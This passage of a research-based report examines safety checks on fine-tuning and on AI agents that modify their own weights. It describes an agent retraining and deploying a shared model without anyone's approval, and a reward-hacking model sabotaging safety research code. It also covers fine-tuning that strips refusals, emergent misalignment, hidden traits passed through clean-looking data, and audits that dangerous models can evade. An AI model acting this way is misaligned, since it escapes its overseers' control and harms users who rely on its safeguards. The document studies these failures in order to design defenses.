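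| Reason for failure | Failed test categories, little about rejected files | Types of harm | No gate described | No gate described |
| Control in use | Warnings, then loss of access (GPT-5 onward) | Content filters | Classifiers, then suspension | Monitoring allowed, immediate suspension possible |

### Harmless data and lost refusals

A data screen is based on the assumption that harmful models come from harmful examples. Qi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* by training GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after training, and GPT-4 graded the answers.

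Fine-tuning on ten openly harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8 to 88.8 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 50 percent in Llama 2. The training cost 20 cents on OpenAI's service, according to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). OpenAI and Microsoft both require at least ten examples. Microsoft tells customers that so few won't noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true for teaching a business task, but ten examples were enough to make these two models stop refusing many harmful requests.

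A good screen should catch those ten examples, but the same study found that models also became less safe after training on ordinary data, which contains nothing for a screen to catch. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to about 32 percent, and Llama 2's rose from 0.3 to about 16 percent. Both models are now old, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues' 2026 experiments, in which safety often recovered as training went on, suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Fraser and colleagues still consider the effect a critical failure, partly because most well-meaning developers probably don't know that they are deploying a less safe model.

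Only testing the trained model can reveal this kind of damage. A few safety examples may then be enough to repair it, since Guo and colleagues restored refusals that way. A provider could mix such examples into every customer's training file, which Egler and colleagues (2025) list as an existing defense in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

The services do at least test refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) describe a less predictable change. They used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In these answers, it recommended violence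 or said that AI should enslave people.

A comparison model trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did one trained on the same insecure answers paired with requests for insecure code to teach a security class. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause the change. The affected model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give such code to an unsuspecting user. A screen that scored only the answers would have treated both insecure-code datasets alike.

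Later work strengthened the evidence for the effect. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) replaced the code with bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, and an adapter with r = 1, the smallest possible, was enough to produce the effect. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which the original team published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of up to 50 percent in newer models. Betley's eight questions were chosen to bring out the behavior, so none of these figures is the rate ordinary users would encounter.

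All of those models learned from written examples, but agents such as Composer learn from rewards. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this kind of training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. Around the time it learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts.

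In the same study, after ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in chat-like conversations but remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent. A gate that relied on a conversation-only test like Microsoft's could pass such a model. The cheating also spread much less to other behavior when the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting. As in the security class, the stated purpose changed what the model learned, so the record of an update should include the prompts as well as the outputs and rewards.

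Composer's invalid tool calls and needless questions were much milder than this, and Cursor has reported no wider change in the model's behavior. Anthropic had also taught its model how to cheat, which Cursor had not done with Composer. Still, the study is a reason to rerun broad tests whenever staff discover reward hacking, even if correcting the reward has fixed the behavior they noticed.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

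A careful reader could have found the bad code or bad advice in the training data from the misalignment experiments. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used data with no such clue. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that were properly formatted numbers and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training.

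A teacher model trained on the insecure code passed on its misalignment through numbers too, although the researchers also deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10 percent of the time, against less than 1 percent for comparison models. Other language models asked to inspect the data could not reliably detect the trait.

The explanation lies in the weights that teacher and student share. Suppose both start from weights θ, and the teacher's training moves it a small distance to θ + δ. On any given inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. One training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. To see whether this change points in the same direction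 as the teacher's, multiply the two together:

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

Because a square cannot be negative, the student moves partly toward the teacher, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the inputs are about. The proof covers only a small step from identical starting weights, but the experiments fit it, since traits generally did not pass between models with different bases.

The effect is also fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) found that small changes to the data, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it. Real logs are messier than lists of numbers, and nobody has shown how much of a trait a model would pick up from them.

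Still, a company that repeatedly retrains one model meets the main condition, because each checkpoint is trained from the previous one. If a faulty checkpoint serves users for a week and the company later trains on that week's logs, removing every visibly bad conversation may not remove the fault. Excluding everything the faulty checkpoint produced would be safer.

### Auditing agents

Harm can enter through data that looks clean and spread to behavior that a fixed test does not cover. Egler and colleagues therefore tried having an AI agent do the inspection, since it can investigate anything suspicious it finds. The agent receives the training data and the model from before and after training. It reads samples of the data, queries both versions of the model, compares their answers and gives the update a risk score. A provider can then hold any update that scores above a chosen limit.

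The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful kinds of fine-tuning from earlier studies and five harmless fine-tuned models, in more than 1,400 audits. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless cases, the best version of the agent detected 56.2 percent of the harmful ones. Basic content moderation of the data detected none of these attacks. The agent was worse at recognizing when harmless training had slightly weakened a model's safety, which is the problem an honest operator is most likely to have.

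All of these checks can be evaded. Egler and colleagues warn that a dangerous dataset may look harmless, and that the model trained on it may behave well throughout evaluation.

Suppose a company running a live loop sends the auditor about 1,750 checkpoints a year, all of them harmless. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the auditor would hold about 17 or 18 of them, or one every three weeks. A person can investigate that many thoroughly. The company might lose a few days of learning to each investigation, so the false alarms would be a nuisance but would not stop the loop.

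How much an alarm means depends on how common harmful updates are:

| Harmful updates among 1,750 | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 17.5 | 3 percent |
| 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 17.4 | 24 percent |
| 50 | 28.1 | 21.9 | 17.0 | 62 percent |

If harmful updates are rare, nearly every alarm is false, and staff may begin to approve flagged updates without investigating. The 1 percent figure is also uncertain because it comes from repeated audits of only five harmless models. A false alarm rate of 5 percent would mean about 88 false alarms a year, more than one a week.

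Detection in a live loop could be better or worse than the 56.2 percent rate suggests. A fault that persists across checkpoints is audited repeatedly, and if each audit had an independent 56.2 percent chance of finding it, three audits would find it 92 percent of the time. The audits are unlikely to be independent, because an auditor that does not check for a problem on Monday will probably not check for it on Tuesday. Detection could also be worse because each checkpoint in a live loop differs very little from its parent, whereas the test cases came from complete fine-tuning runs. Also comparing the candidate with a month-old checkpoint would give the auditor a larger difference to examine.

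### What carries over to an agent that keeps learning

The most useful practice to copy is testing the trained model against a pass mark that the proposer cannot change. The test works the same way whether the training data came from a customer's file or a million conversations. Separate permissions for training and deployment would also work for agents that keep learning, provided that the agent has neither permission to deploy nor the right to grant it. An agent that runs on its owner's server has none of these controls unless the owner builds them.

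Another approach is to test a base model for the worst update that anyone might make. Before releasing Inkling's weights, Thinking Machines Lab trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests and measured how much they could help with weapons and cyberattacks. These versions were no more dangerous than other open-weight models. An operator could run a similar test on an agent before letting it learn. The test addresses deliberate misuse of what the model can already do, but it cannot predict which habits the agent will pick up from its users. The operator would also need to repeat it if continued training made the agent more capable.

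The data gates work poorly for a model that learns from live use. A customer of a fine-tuning service submits a finished file, accepts responsibility for it and can answer questions about it. The data in a live loop comes from many people who are doing their own work. A programmer who rejects a suggestion may not know that the rejection will become a training example, and has not vouched for it as one. Staff could read only a tiny sample of the data in the few hours between checkpoints.

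Reinforcement learning also changes what needs screening. On Google's service, a customer can supply a few dozen prompts and a program that scores the model's answers, and the model learns from its own attempts. The prompts may be harmless while the scoring program rewards something harmful. When a model learns from live use, users' reactions and the company's formula for converting them into rewards serve the same purpose as the prompts' scoring program. A data check would have to cover that formula too, and the formula caused the problem in both of Composer's known cases.

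It is also unclear who should receive failure messages in a live loop. When Microsoft rejects a file, it tells the customer to fix the data and try again. If software in a live loop discards a rejected candidate and trains another on the next batch, a candidate with the same fault may pass on a later attempt. If audits were independent, an auditor that detects 56.2 percent of harmful updates would have a 94 percent chance of passing at least one of five. The loop should therefore stop after a rejection until a person has found the cause.

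Fine-tuning services and live learning loops differ most in how they withdraw access. A service that finds a customer abusing a model can close that customer's account without affecting other customers. In a live loop, all users share one set of weights, so closing an account stops new data from that person, but removing what the model has already learned from their data requires a rollback.

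## Experiments with agents that change their own weights

In a fine-tuning service or a live training loop, a company's software does the training, and the model cannot access its own weights. An agent on a self-hosted server may be able to access the weight files, the training code and the command that deploys a new model. In several experiments from 2026, researchers gave agents some or all of this access, in one case without anyone asking the agent to change any weights.

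### A repair that replaced the model

Irregular is an Israeli company that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use to test AI models, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026). Its *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published on September 16, 2026, describes a system in which one copy of an open-weight model ran a coding agent and another ran an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded their weights from the same checkpoint, which is a natural arrangement for an organization that hosts one capable model for many uses.

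The application translated plain-language requests into kelp, a query language that Irregular had invented. For example, if a user asked for a new column holding each row's rating minus 1.09, the application had to write the kelp command to add it. The model could not have learned kelp in pre-training, and the application initially scored 0 percent on a held-out set of queries, so any later success would come from the agent's work.

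Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. Irregular did not mention training, weights or deployment in the instruction. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training utilities, the model's weights and the deployment path, so it could choose where to fix the problem. It traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned that model and deployed the result. A programmer might first have tried adding kelp's rules and some examples to the application's prompt. After the agent's change, the application and every new instance of the coding agent used the new weights.

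Irregular calls this agentic self-modification, meaning that an agent changes the deployed model without an explicit instruction to train, update weights or deploy. The definition does not depend on the agent's motives, so an agent can meet it while only trying to fix a translator that loads the same file as the agent.

### When agents propose training

Irregular found that capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it. Their environment strongly affected this. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training tools and the weights, and less likely when the application had a clear fix of its own. They completed the full update less reliably than they proposed it.

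The effect of an obvious fix is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the agents treated training as one possible repair among several and didn't seek it out for its own sake. Operators can use this by documenting the ordinary fix where an agent will find it. The effect of the tools is harder to avoid, since some operators have good reasons to keep training software near their models. Agents may have taken the software's presence as a hint that training was part of the job.

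Irregular's executive summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Even exact rates would be a poor guide to how often this happens in real organizations. The researchers put the weights, the training tools and the deployment path within reach of one agent, then gave it a task that the model could not do at all. How often the same thing happens elsewhere also depends on:

- how many organizations give an agent all three kinds of access
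- how many maintenance tasks come down to a weakness in the model
- how often somebody notices the plan and stops it

A laboratory cannot measure any of these. Operators could come closer to measuring them by regularly comparing the hash of the model in service with the hash of the last model they approved. Without that comparison, an operator in this situation might notice only that the application had started to work.

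### Two permissions without an approval

The new weights can include changes beyond the intended repair. Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, self-modification removed a learned refusal. Because all the services and coding agents shared one model, each change reached all of them.

Deleting the original document or restricting who may open it no longer protects the information. The lost refusal is less surprising, since fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened refusals in several earlier experiments. But in those experiments somebody had decided to fine-tune the model and could have tested it afterward, whereas here a person who had asked for better database queries might have had no reason to test refusals.

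Irregular's main conclusion is that combining permitted actions can produce lasting changes that were "never separately authorized". A server usually checks permissions one action at a time. It can confirm that the agent's account may start a training job and that the same account may load a model file. An operator may well have allowed both, since training and deployment can each be legitimate engineering work. But nobody had decided that this agent could change the model that everything else depended on.

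Irregular asked for an outcome and left the method open, which is a good argument that its instruction authorized changes inside the application. A human engineer with the same instruction would have had some freedom too. The argument is weak for the update to the shared model, because a manager who may order repairs to a translator isn't necessarily entitled to alter the company's coding agent. In a real company, the people responsible for the other services would have had no say in the update.

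The agent took at least four of the seven roles in an update: it proposed the change, supplied the data, trained the candidate and deployed it. It also had the test tools. Nobody approved the update. Irregular therefore wants controls on whether changing the model is within the scope of a task, and on how the resulting model is evaluated and approved. Permission to train cannot replace approval of the result, because a manager who tells an agent that it may fine-tune the model still doesn't know what the training will do to the model's refusals or to the other services.

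### Models that write their own updates

Other researchers have built systems in which a model is designed to update itself. These systems differ in how much of the update the model writes and who decides whether to keep it.

In SEAL, described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model writes training examples and chooses settings, and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning turns them into an adapter. The model earns a reward based on how well its adapted version performs, so it learns to write more useful examples. In one test, the adapted model answered 47 percent of questions about a passage it could no longer see, compared with 33.5 percent after training on the passage alone. Zhang and Li note in *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) that SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode. No adapted model goes into service, so there is no update to approve. If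 an operator kept the weights, the agent would continually retrain itself on examples it had written.

Ordinary training calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, blocked gradients and had a model use code to write new weights for itself, a method they call self-rewriting. The model, a 27-billion-weight version of the open-weight Qwen3.5, could read its weights, look at its graded answers to mathematics problems and run itself a limited number of times.

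Its main fault was that it often failed to stop. With answers limited to 4,096 tokens, 80.5 percent ran out of space, but 96 percent of the finished ones were correct. The model tried to find the cause in its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. At layer 8 it averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gave a direction u. The model then replaced each of the layer's two output matrices W with

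W − 0.05uuᵀW

The term uuᵀW is the part of the layer's output along u. The edit removes 5 percent of that part and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

A second version of the experiment added a test: before the model submitted or withdrew an edit, software tried the edit once on problems the model had no access to. In the first eight sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best of the three raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8 percent, on 490 problems the model had never seen. It added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of space. Each session started from the original weights, so the results do not show that one self-edit makes the next one better.

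In Zhang and Li's system, SELFWRITE, a model writes an edit to its own weights, and the edited model then writes the next one. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, first answers 500 new mathematics problems four times each. In each of eight separate sessions, it then studies its answers and writes a program that constructs a small edit to its weights. Software scores each candidate edit on a hidden set of 500 other problems and merges the best one if it beats the current model. After five generations, accuracy had risen from 73.95 to 76.45 percent on the hidden set, and from 76.30 to 77.75 percent on a test set that was not used to select edits.

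*SIA*, which Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues introduced in 2026, updates both a model's weights and the software around it. After receiving a task description and a verifier (a program that checks results), it works "without further human intervention". People decide what the verifier checks instead of deciding on each update separately.

| System | What the model writes | Signal | Result | Who decides to keep the update |
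|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Training examples and settings | Performance of the adapted model | 47 percent on one test, up from 33.5 | Nobody; the weights are temporary |
| Self-rewriting | Code that changes the weights | Practice problems in mathematics | Up to 6.6 points more accurate | The model, after an outside test in the later sessions |
| SELFWRITE | A program that builds a small edit | Hidden problems in mathematics | 1.45 points more accurate on the separate test | A fixed rule |

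### What goes wrong when a model judges its own update

The 27-billion-weight model was fairly cautious. Fan and colleagues also gave the same task and tools to smaller models from the same family. The smallest made no edit. A model with 4 billion weights added random noise to its own weights, and the edited versions solved no problems in its own tests. It kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end of its session. A model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 percent to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not have revealed a loss.

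An operator can prevent that last mistake by choosing the test problems independently of the proposer, as the providers of some fine-tuning services do. But even an update that passes may contain harmful parts. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the large model with random noise, and the copy could no longer solve any problems. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the damaged matrix, limited its extreme values and raised the copy's accuracy to 33 percent, compared with 58.5 percent for the original.

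The model had also changed 19 healthy matrices. When the researchers applied only its change to the damaged one, accuracy reached 55 percent, so the other changes had lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model's own tests compared the repaired copy with the broken one, so the whole repair looked like a clear success. Fan and colleagues point out that people can read, compare and undo each edit because the model writes it as code. A reviewer could have asked why the code changed 20 matrices when only one looked badly damaged, but it took a separate test to find out that the other 19 changes did harm.

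SELFWRITE does not let the model decide which edits to accept, but its rule accepts any improvement, however small. The third edit raised the score by 0.10 points. With 500 problems and four answers to each, that is a net gain of two correct answers in 2,000, which could easily be due to chance. The loop could also test up to 40 candidates on the same 500 problems over five generations, which favors edits that happen to suit those problems. This probably helps explain why the gain was 2.50 points on the hidden set but only 1.45 on the separate test.

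Zhang and Li also limit the size of each edit to 10 percent of the matrix it changes, by a standard measure of matrix size. This limit can prevent gross damage but doesn't guarantee a small effect on behavior. The helpful edit at layer 8 changed its two matrices by only 0.6 and 0.1 percent, and Turner and colleagues had produced broad misalignment with the smallest possible adapter. SELFWRITE stores every accepted edit so a person can examine or reverse it. The operator should also keep the earlier checkpoint, because the system rounds the weights after each merge and subtracting the edit may not restore them exactly.

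The self-rewriting model submitted three edits in its first eight sessions with an outside test, and SELFWRITE accepted four others. The tests used to decide on these seven edits scored only answers to mathematics problems, so none of the edits had to preserve refusals or honesty.

Fan and colleagues conclude that every new version a model makes of itself needs to be evaluated for safety as well as for the task, and that a person should confirm it before use. Wen (2026) likewise names independent validation as a central constraint in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Wen finds that systems can retain useful changes, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

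### Who holds the weights and the gates

How easily an agent could make such an update in practice depends on who has custody of the weights, the tools and the tests.

| | Closed service | Operator-hosted agent | Agent with write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Operator | Operator owns them, agent can overwrite them |
| Training tools | Provider | Operator | Agent can use them or edit the weights directly |
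| Tests | Provider, sometimes also the customer | Operator, if there are any | Agent can run them and may be able to change them |
| Deployment | Provider, or a customer with permission | Operator | Agent |
| Earlier checkpoints | Provider, until it retires the model | Operator, if anyone saved them | Safe only where the agent cannot write |

With a closed service, a customer's agent can at most submit data and request a training job. The provider can refuse the data, reject the trained model or withdraw access later, and the agent cannot turn off any of these checks. But one company controls everything, and outsiders see little of what it does. The checks also protect only against customers' agents. A coding agent that works inside the provider, with access to its training systems, is in much the same position as the agent in Irregular's experiment.

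An operator who downloads an open-weight model loses the provider's data screening, tests and ability to suspend a dangerous model. But the operator can examine the exact file in use, keep old versions as long as it likes and write tests for its own business. If the agent has no access to the weights, a person or a scheduled job still has to start each update, which is a natural point for approval.

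Once an agent can write to its weights and load them, it can update itself without anyone's approval. Any remaining check is software on a machine where the agent works, and how well it works depends on whether the agent can change it. For example, a test suite in the same code repository is a weak check if the agent may edit the tests.

Removing an agent's write access to its weights is a stronger control than removing the training software. Irregular's results suggest that removing the software would make agents less likely to propose an update. But the self-rewriting experiments show that a capable model can alter its weights usefully without any training software, as long as it can run itself and write to the file. The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours each on a single GPU, the type of processor that usually runs such models. Fan and colleagues supplied a framework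 and a helper function, so an unassisted agent would have a harder time.

The same experiments show why it helps to keep a record that the agent doesn't control. In the repair task, the researchers wanted the model to work without seeing the undamaged weights, but they had not blocked it from opening files. Without a record of the code it ran, they could not have ruled out that it had looked. The record showed that none of that code had opened the original file.

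Sharing one checkpoint makes each of these problems worse. If the application in Irregular's experiment had loaded its own copy of the weights, the coding agent could still have retrained that copy without approval, but replacing only that copy would not have changed the agent.

### The agent as a source of its own training data

An agent can influence its next version without access to the weights. When a developer trains on an agent's work, the agent's decisions determine which training examples exist. Composer's needless questions are a simple case, because each time it asked one, it avoided making a risky edit that the developer could have used for training.

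The selection of training examples can have a similar effect even when the reward is sensible. A customer-service agent might handle 1,000 cases a week and pass the 100 hardest to human staff. Suppose the developer trains the next version only on cases that the agent closed to the customer's satisfaction. Every example may be good, but none shows the agent recognizing that a case needs a person. The next version may therefore hand over fewer cases, although nobody proposed that change and a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the training examples.

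In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), the safety laboratory Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions in training would affect later models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, and Apollo warns that a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

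Developers cannot simply exclude an agent's own work from training data, because reinforcement learning like Cursor's depends on it. They can record the agent as a data supplier, along with the rule that selected each example. They should also keep a sample of the cases the rule left out. In the customer-service example, developers would find the missing handovers before training began by comparing the 900 closed cases with all 1,000.

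## Measuring where an update changed behavior

The model that repaired a damaged copy of itself also changed 19 healthy matrices, but its own tests showed only the improvement. An approver needs evidence that an update did what its proposer declared and little else. At the insurer, for example, the head of claims might approve an update to the handling of car accidents and want to know that decisions about house fires stayed the same. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, developed a way to measure this and tried it on more than 250 trained models.

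### Declaring the region first

Before training, the developer describes the inputs that the update should affect. Usama and Qadir call this set of inputs a declared change envelope, written E. The description can be a rule such as "all car accident claims", a sentence that a fixed AI judge applies to each input, or a numerical score with a threshold. The developer publishes a hash of the description to commit to its wording.

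After training, the operator runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same traffic. Leakage, written λ, is the probability that the two models make different decisions on an input outside E. Nobody has to know which decision was right, so the operator can use ordinary traffic without paying experts to label it. However, a corrected mistake outside E counts as leakage just as a new mistake does.

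A developer could cheat by declaring a region E that covers everything, because then nothing lies outside it. Every leakage figure therefore needs to come with m, the share of traffic inside E. The hash is meant to stop a developer from waiting to see where decisions changed and then drawing the region around them. But it proves only that the description existed when the hash was published, not that training started later. If training came first, the statistics would still hold, since they require only that nobody chose E by looking at the audit data, but the declaration would no longer be evidence of what the developer had intended. An approver could reduce this risk by releasing the training data only after receiving the hash.

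The declaration should also state how much leakage is acceptable and how many candidates the developer will test. Usama and Qadir left the tolerance out of their hashes, so for one of their tests they had to divide the permitted error rate by 16 to allow for four possible tolerances and four candidates.

### Why a cap on total change fails

A simpler rule would limit the share of all decisions that an update may change. Call this share φ, and let λ_in be the share of decisions that change inside the declared region. Then

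φ = m·λ_in + (1 − m)·λ

One update taught Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, a company's new rule that science and technology news be filed under business. The declared region was sorting news articles by topic, which made up 8.9 percent of the traffic. The update changed 23.7 percent of the decisions there. Even with no leakage outside that region, it would have changed 2.1 percent of all decisions (0.089 × 0.237).

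A 2 percent cap would therefore reject this update even if it changed no decisions outside its region. A 5 percent cap could accept it, but would also accept an update that made none of its intended changes and changed 5.5 percent of the decisions outside its region (0.05 ÷ 0.911). A limit on λ avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the intended change.

### A certificate that allows continuous checking

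Suppose the approver will accept at most 5 percent leakage and a 5 percent risk of wrongly certifying an update that exceeds it. If the true leakage is 5 percent, the chance that n out-of-scope inputs all show no changed decision is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at n = 59. An operator who decides beforehand to check exactly 59 inputs, and finds no changed decisions, can issue the certificate.

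Most operators would instead watch the results arrive, continue if they saw a changed decision, and stop when the numbers looked good. Each look gives a bad update another chance to pass. When Usama and Qadir simulated updates whose leakage was exactly at a 2 percent tolerance and recalculated a standard statistical bound after every five inputs, the bound wrongly certified 33 percent of the updates.

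Their remedy works like a fair bet. Let p be a leakage rate that the operator wants to rule out, and let q be some other rate. The operator starts with a score of 1. After each input, the operator multiplies the score by q/p if the decision changed and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it did not. If the true rate is p, the average multiplier is

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = q + (1 − q) = 1

The score then doesn't tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks it. If it reaches 20, the operator can reject p with at most a 5 percent risk of rejecting it wrongly.

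The operator does not know which q to bet on, so the method averages the score over every q from 0 to 1. After t inputs with no changed decision, the average of (1 − q)ᵗ is 1/(t + 1), and the score against p = 0.05 is

1 / [(t + 1) × 0.95ᵗ]

The score reaches 20 when (t + 1) × 0.95ᵗ falls to 0.05. This value is 0.0503 at t = 157 and 0.0480 at t = 158, so the certificate needs 158 inputs. By then the scores against all higher leakage rates have also passed 20. If one of the decisions had changed, the operator would have needed 210 inputs.

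Being able to check the result at any time therefore requires about 100 extra inputs in the best case. A second version of the test needs at most 72, but it works only for a tolerance that the operator fixed in advance. The first version gives the operator a valid upper limit on leakage at any moment. A busy service could run either version in very little time, so this kind of evidence could keep up with a loop that ships an update every five hours.

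Both versions assume that the audited inputs are a random sample of real traffic and that nobody used them to train or select the candidate. A company that trains on live use would have to set some of its traffic aside for audits.

This kind of audit also cannot certify leakage below the rate at which a model's answers change without any update. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can cause tiny rounding differences that sometimes change an answer. When Usama and Qadir put the same questions to the same model in different batches, 0.71 percent of decisions changed for Qwen and 0.95 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, another open-weight model. Commercial services can be noisier. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier tests in which the same version of a model gave inconsistent answers 2.8 percent of the time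 for GPT-3.5 and 7.0 percent for GPT-4.

### Where the updates acted

Usama and Qadir trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights on narrow tasks and compared each with the model it would replace. They used 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven areas, including medicine, law, news and general knowledge. They took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's decision.

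For the medical, legal and news updates trained with LoRA, only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. The news update moved about 83 percent of science and technology articles to business, as intended. But it also changed 21.8 percent of Qwen's decisions on everything else, and accuracy there fell by 10.5 points.

Part of the reason was that the training data happened to always list science and technology as option D and business as option C, so the model partly learned to answer C instead of D. More than 80 percent of the unwanted changes were switches to C. When the researchers shuffled the options, leakage fell to 7.9 percent and the intended change remained. A person reading the training examples might have approved them all, since each one applied the filing rule correctly.

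The medical update did less visible damage. Qwen's accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, so an ordinary test would have shown a small improvement. But 9.9 percent of its decisions there had changed, and 7.7 percent had switched between right and wrong. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar pattern between official releases of Llama and Qwen models. Most test questions showed no reliable change, but on those that could vary, large gains and losses mostly cancelled out, leaving a small net gain.

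Whether this matters depends on the use. A company that cares only about average accuracy could reasonably accept the medical update. An insurer might not, because customers with identical claims would get different decisions before and after an update that was supposed to be about something else.

Developers can't easily avoid the problem by declaring a better region. An AI judge that read a description of each update's purpose did little better than chance at predicting which decisions outside the region would change. A short trial training run predicted these changes well for seven of eight combinations of update and model. Even then, the region would have had to cover 19 to 40 percent of all traffic to hold leakage to 5 percent.

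### Anchoring an update to the incumbent

Leakage closely followed one measurement, the KL divergence between the old and new models on inputs outside the region. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the incumbent gives answer y the probability p₀(y) and the candidate gives it p₁(y), then

KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) = Σ p₀(y) · ln[p₀(y) / p₁(y)]

with the sum taken over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. Suppose the incumbent gives 60 percent to "approve" and 40 percent to "reject", and an update moves both to 50 percent. The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8), or about 0.020, and the decision is about to flip.

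Usama and Qadir prove that a decision can change only if the KL divergence on that input is at least g²/2, where g is the gap in probability between the incumbent's two most likely answers. In the example g is 0.2, so the minimum is 0.02. If the incumbent had given its top answer a probability of 98 percent, changing the decision would have required a much larger shift in the probabilities. Ordinary updates therefore mostly overturn close decisions.

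Across 256 trained variants, the rank correlation between leakage and average KL divergence outside the region was 0.94, where 1 would mean both ranked the variants identically. The proof gives a reason to expect that reducing one reduces the other, and the results of the remedies tested are consistent with that, though the correlation alone would not show it.

The common remedies limit other things, such as the update's overall size or the model's behavior on its training examples. Training Qwen more gently never brought the news update's leakage below 12.1 percent. Applying the update at a quarter of its strength reduced leakage to 4.4 percent, but it also reduced the share of science and technology articles that moved from 83 percent to 36 percent. A strong penalty for departing from the incumbent on the training examples reduced leakage enough to certify the update, but almost none of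 the articles moved.

What worked was to penalize departures from the incumbent on other inputs. In this method, called anchoring, the developer collects ordinary prompts in the format the model will meet in use, records the incumbent's answer probabilities, and trains the candidate to minimize

task error + β × average KL(incumbent ‖ candidate) on those prompts

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The prompts need no labels. Developers already used similar penalties for other purposes. Usama and Qadir's contribution was to show that one can bring leakage low enough to certify. With β = 1, the results were:

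| Model and update | Intended gain, plain | Intended gain, anchored | Leakage, plain | Leakage, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 2.2 points | 2.2 points | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 8.1 | 6.9 | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, news | 82.7 | 84.3 | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 1.3 | 2.5 | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 8.8 | 11.7 | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama, news | 83.1 | 83.9 | 30.5% | 2.7% |

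None of the plain updates could qualify for a 5 percent certificate. With anchoring and the best choice of β, all six could, and certification required between 200 and 1,750 out-of-scope inputs. The result held when the researchers retrained the models and audited them on nearly 12,000 held-out questions.

Anchoring reduces the intended gain when that gain is small. On a larger set of medical questions, the plain Qwen update gained 2.8 points and the anchored versions only 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring also preserves the incumbent's errors outside the region, so a developer who wants to correct those errors has to declare them. And anchoring didn't always work. No version of Mistral-7B, a third open-weight model, received a 5 percent certificate in most of the audits. Training that adjusted all the weights produced a model that received one only when the training steps were very small.

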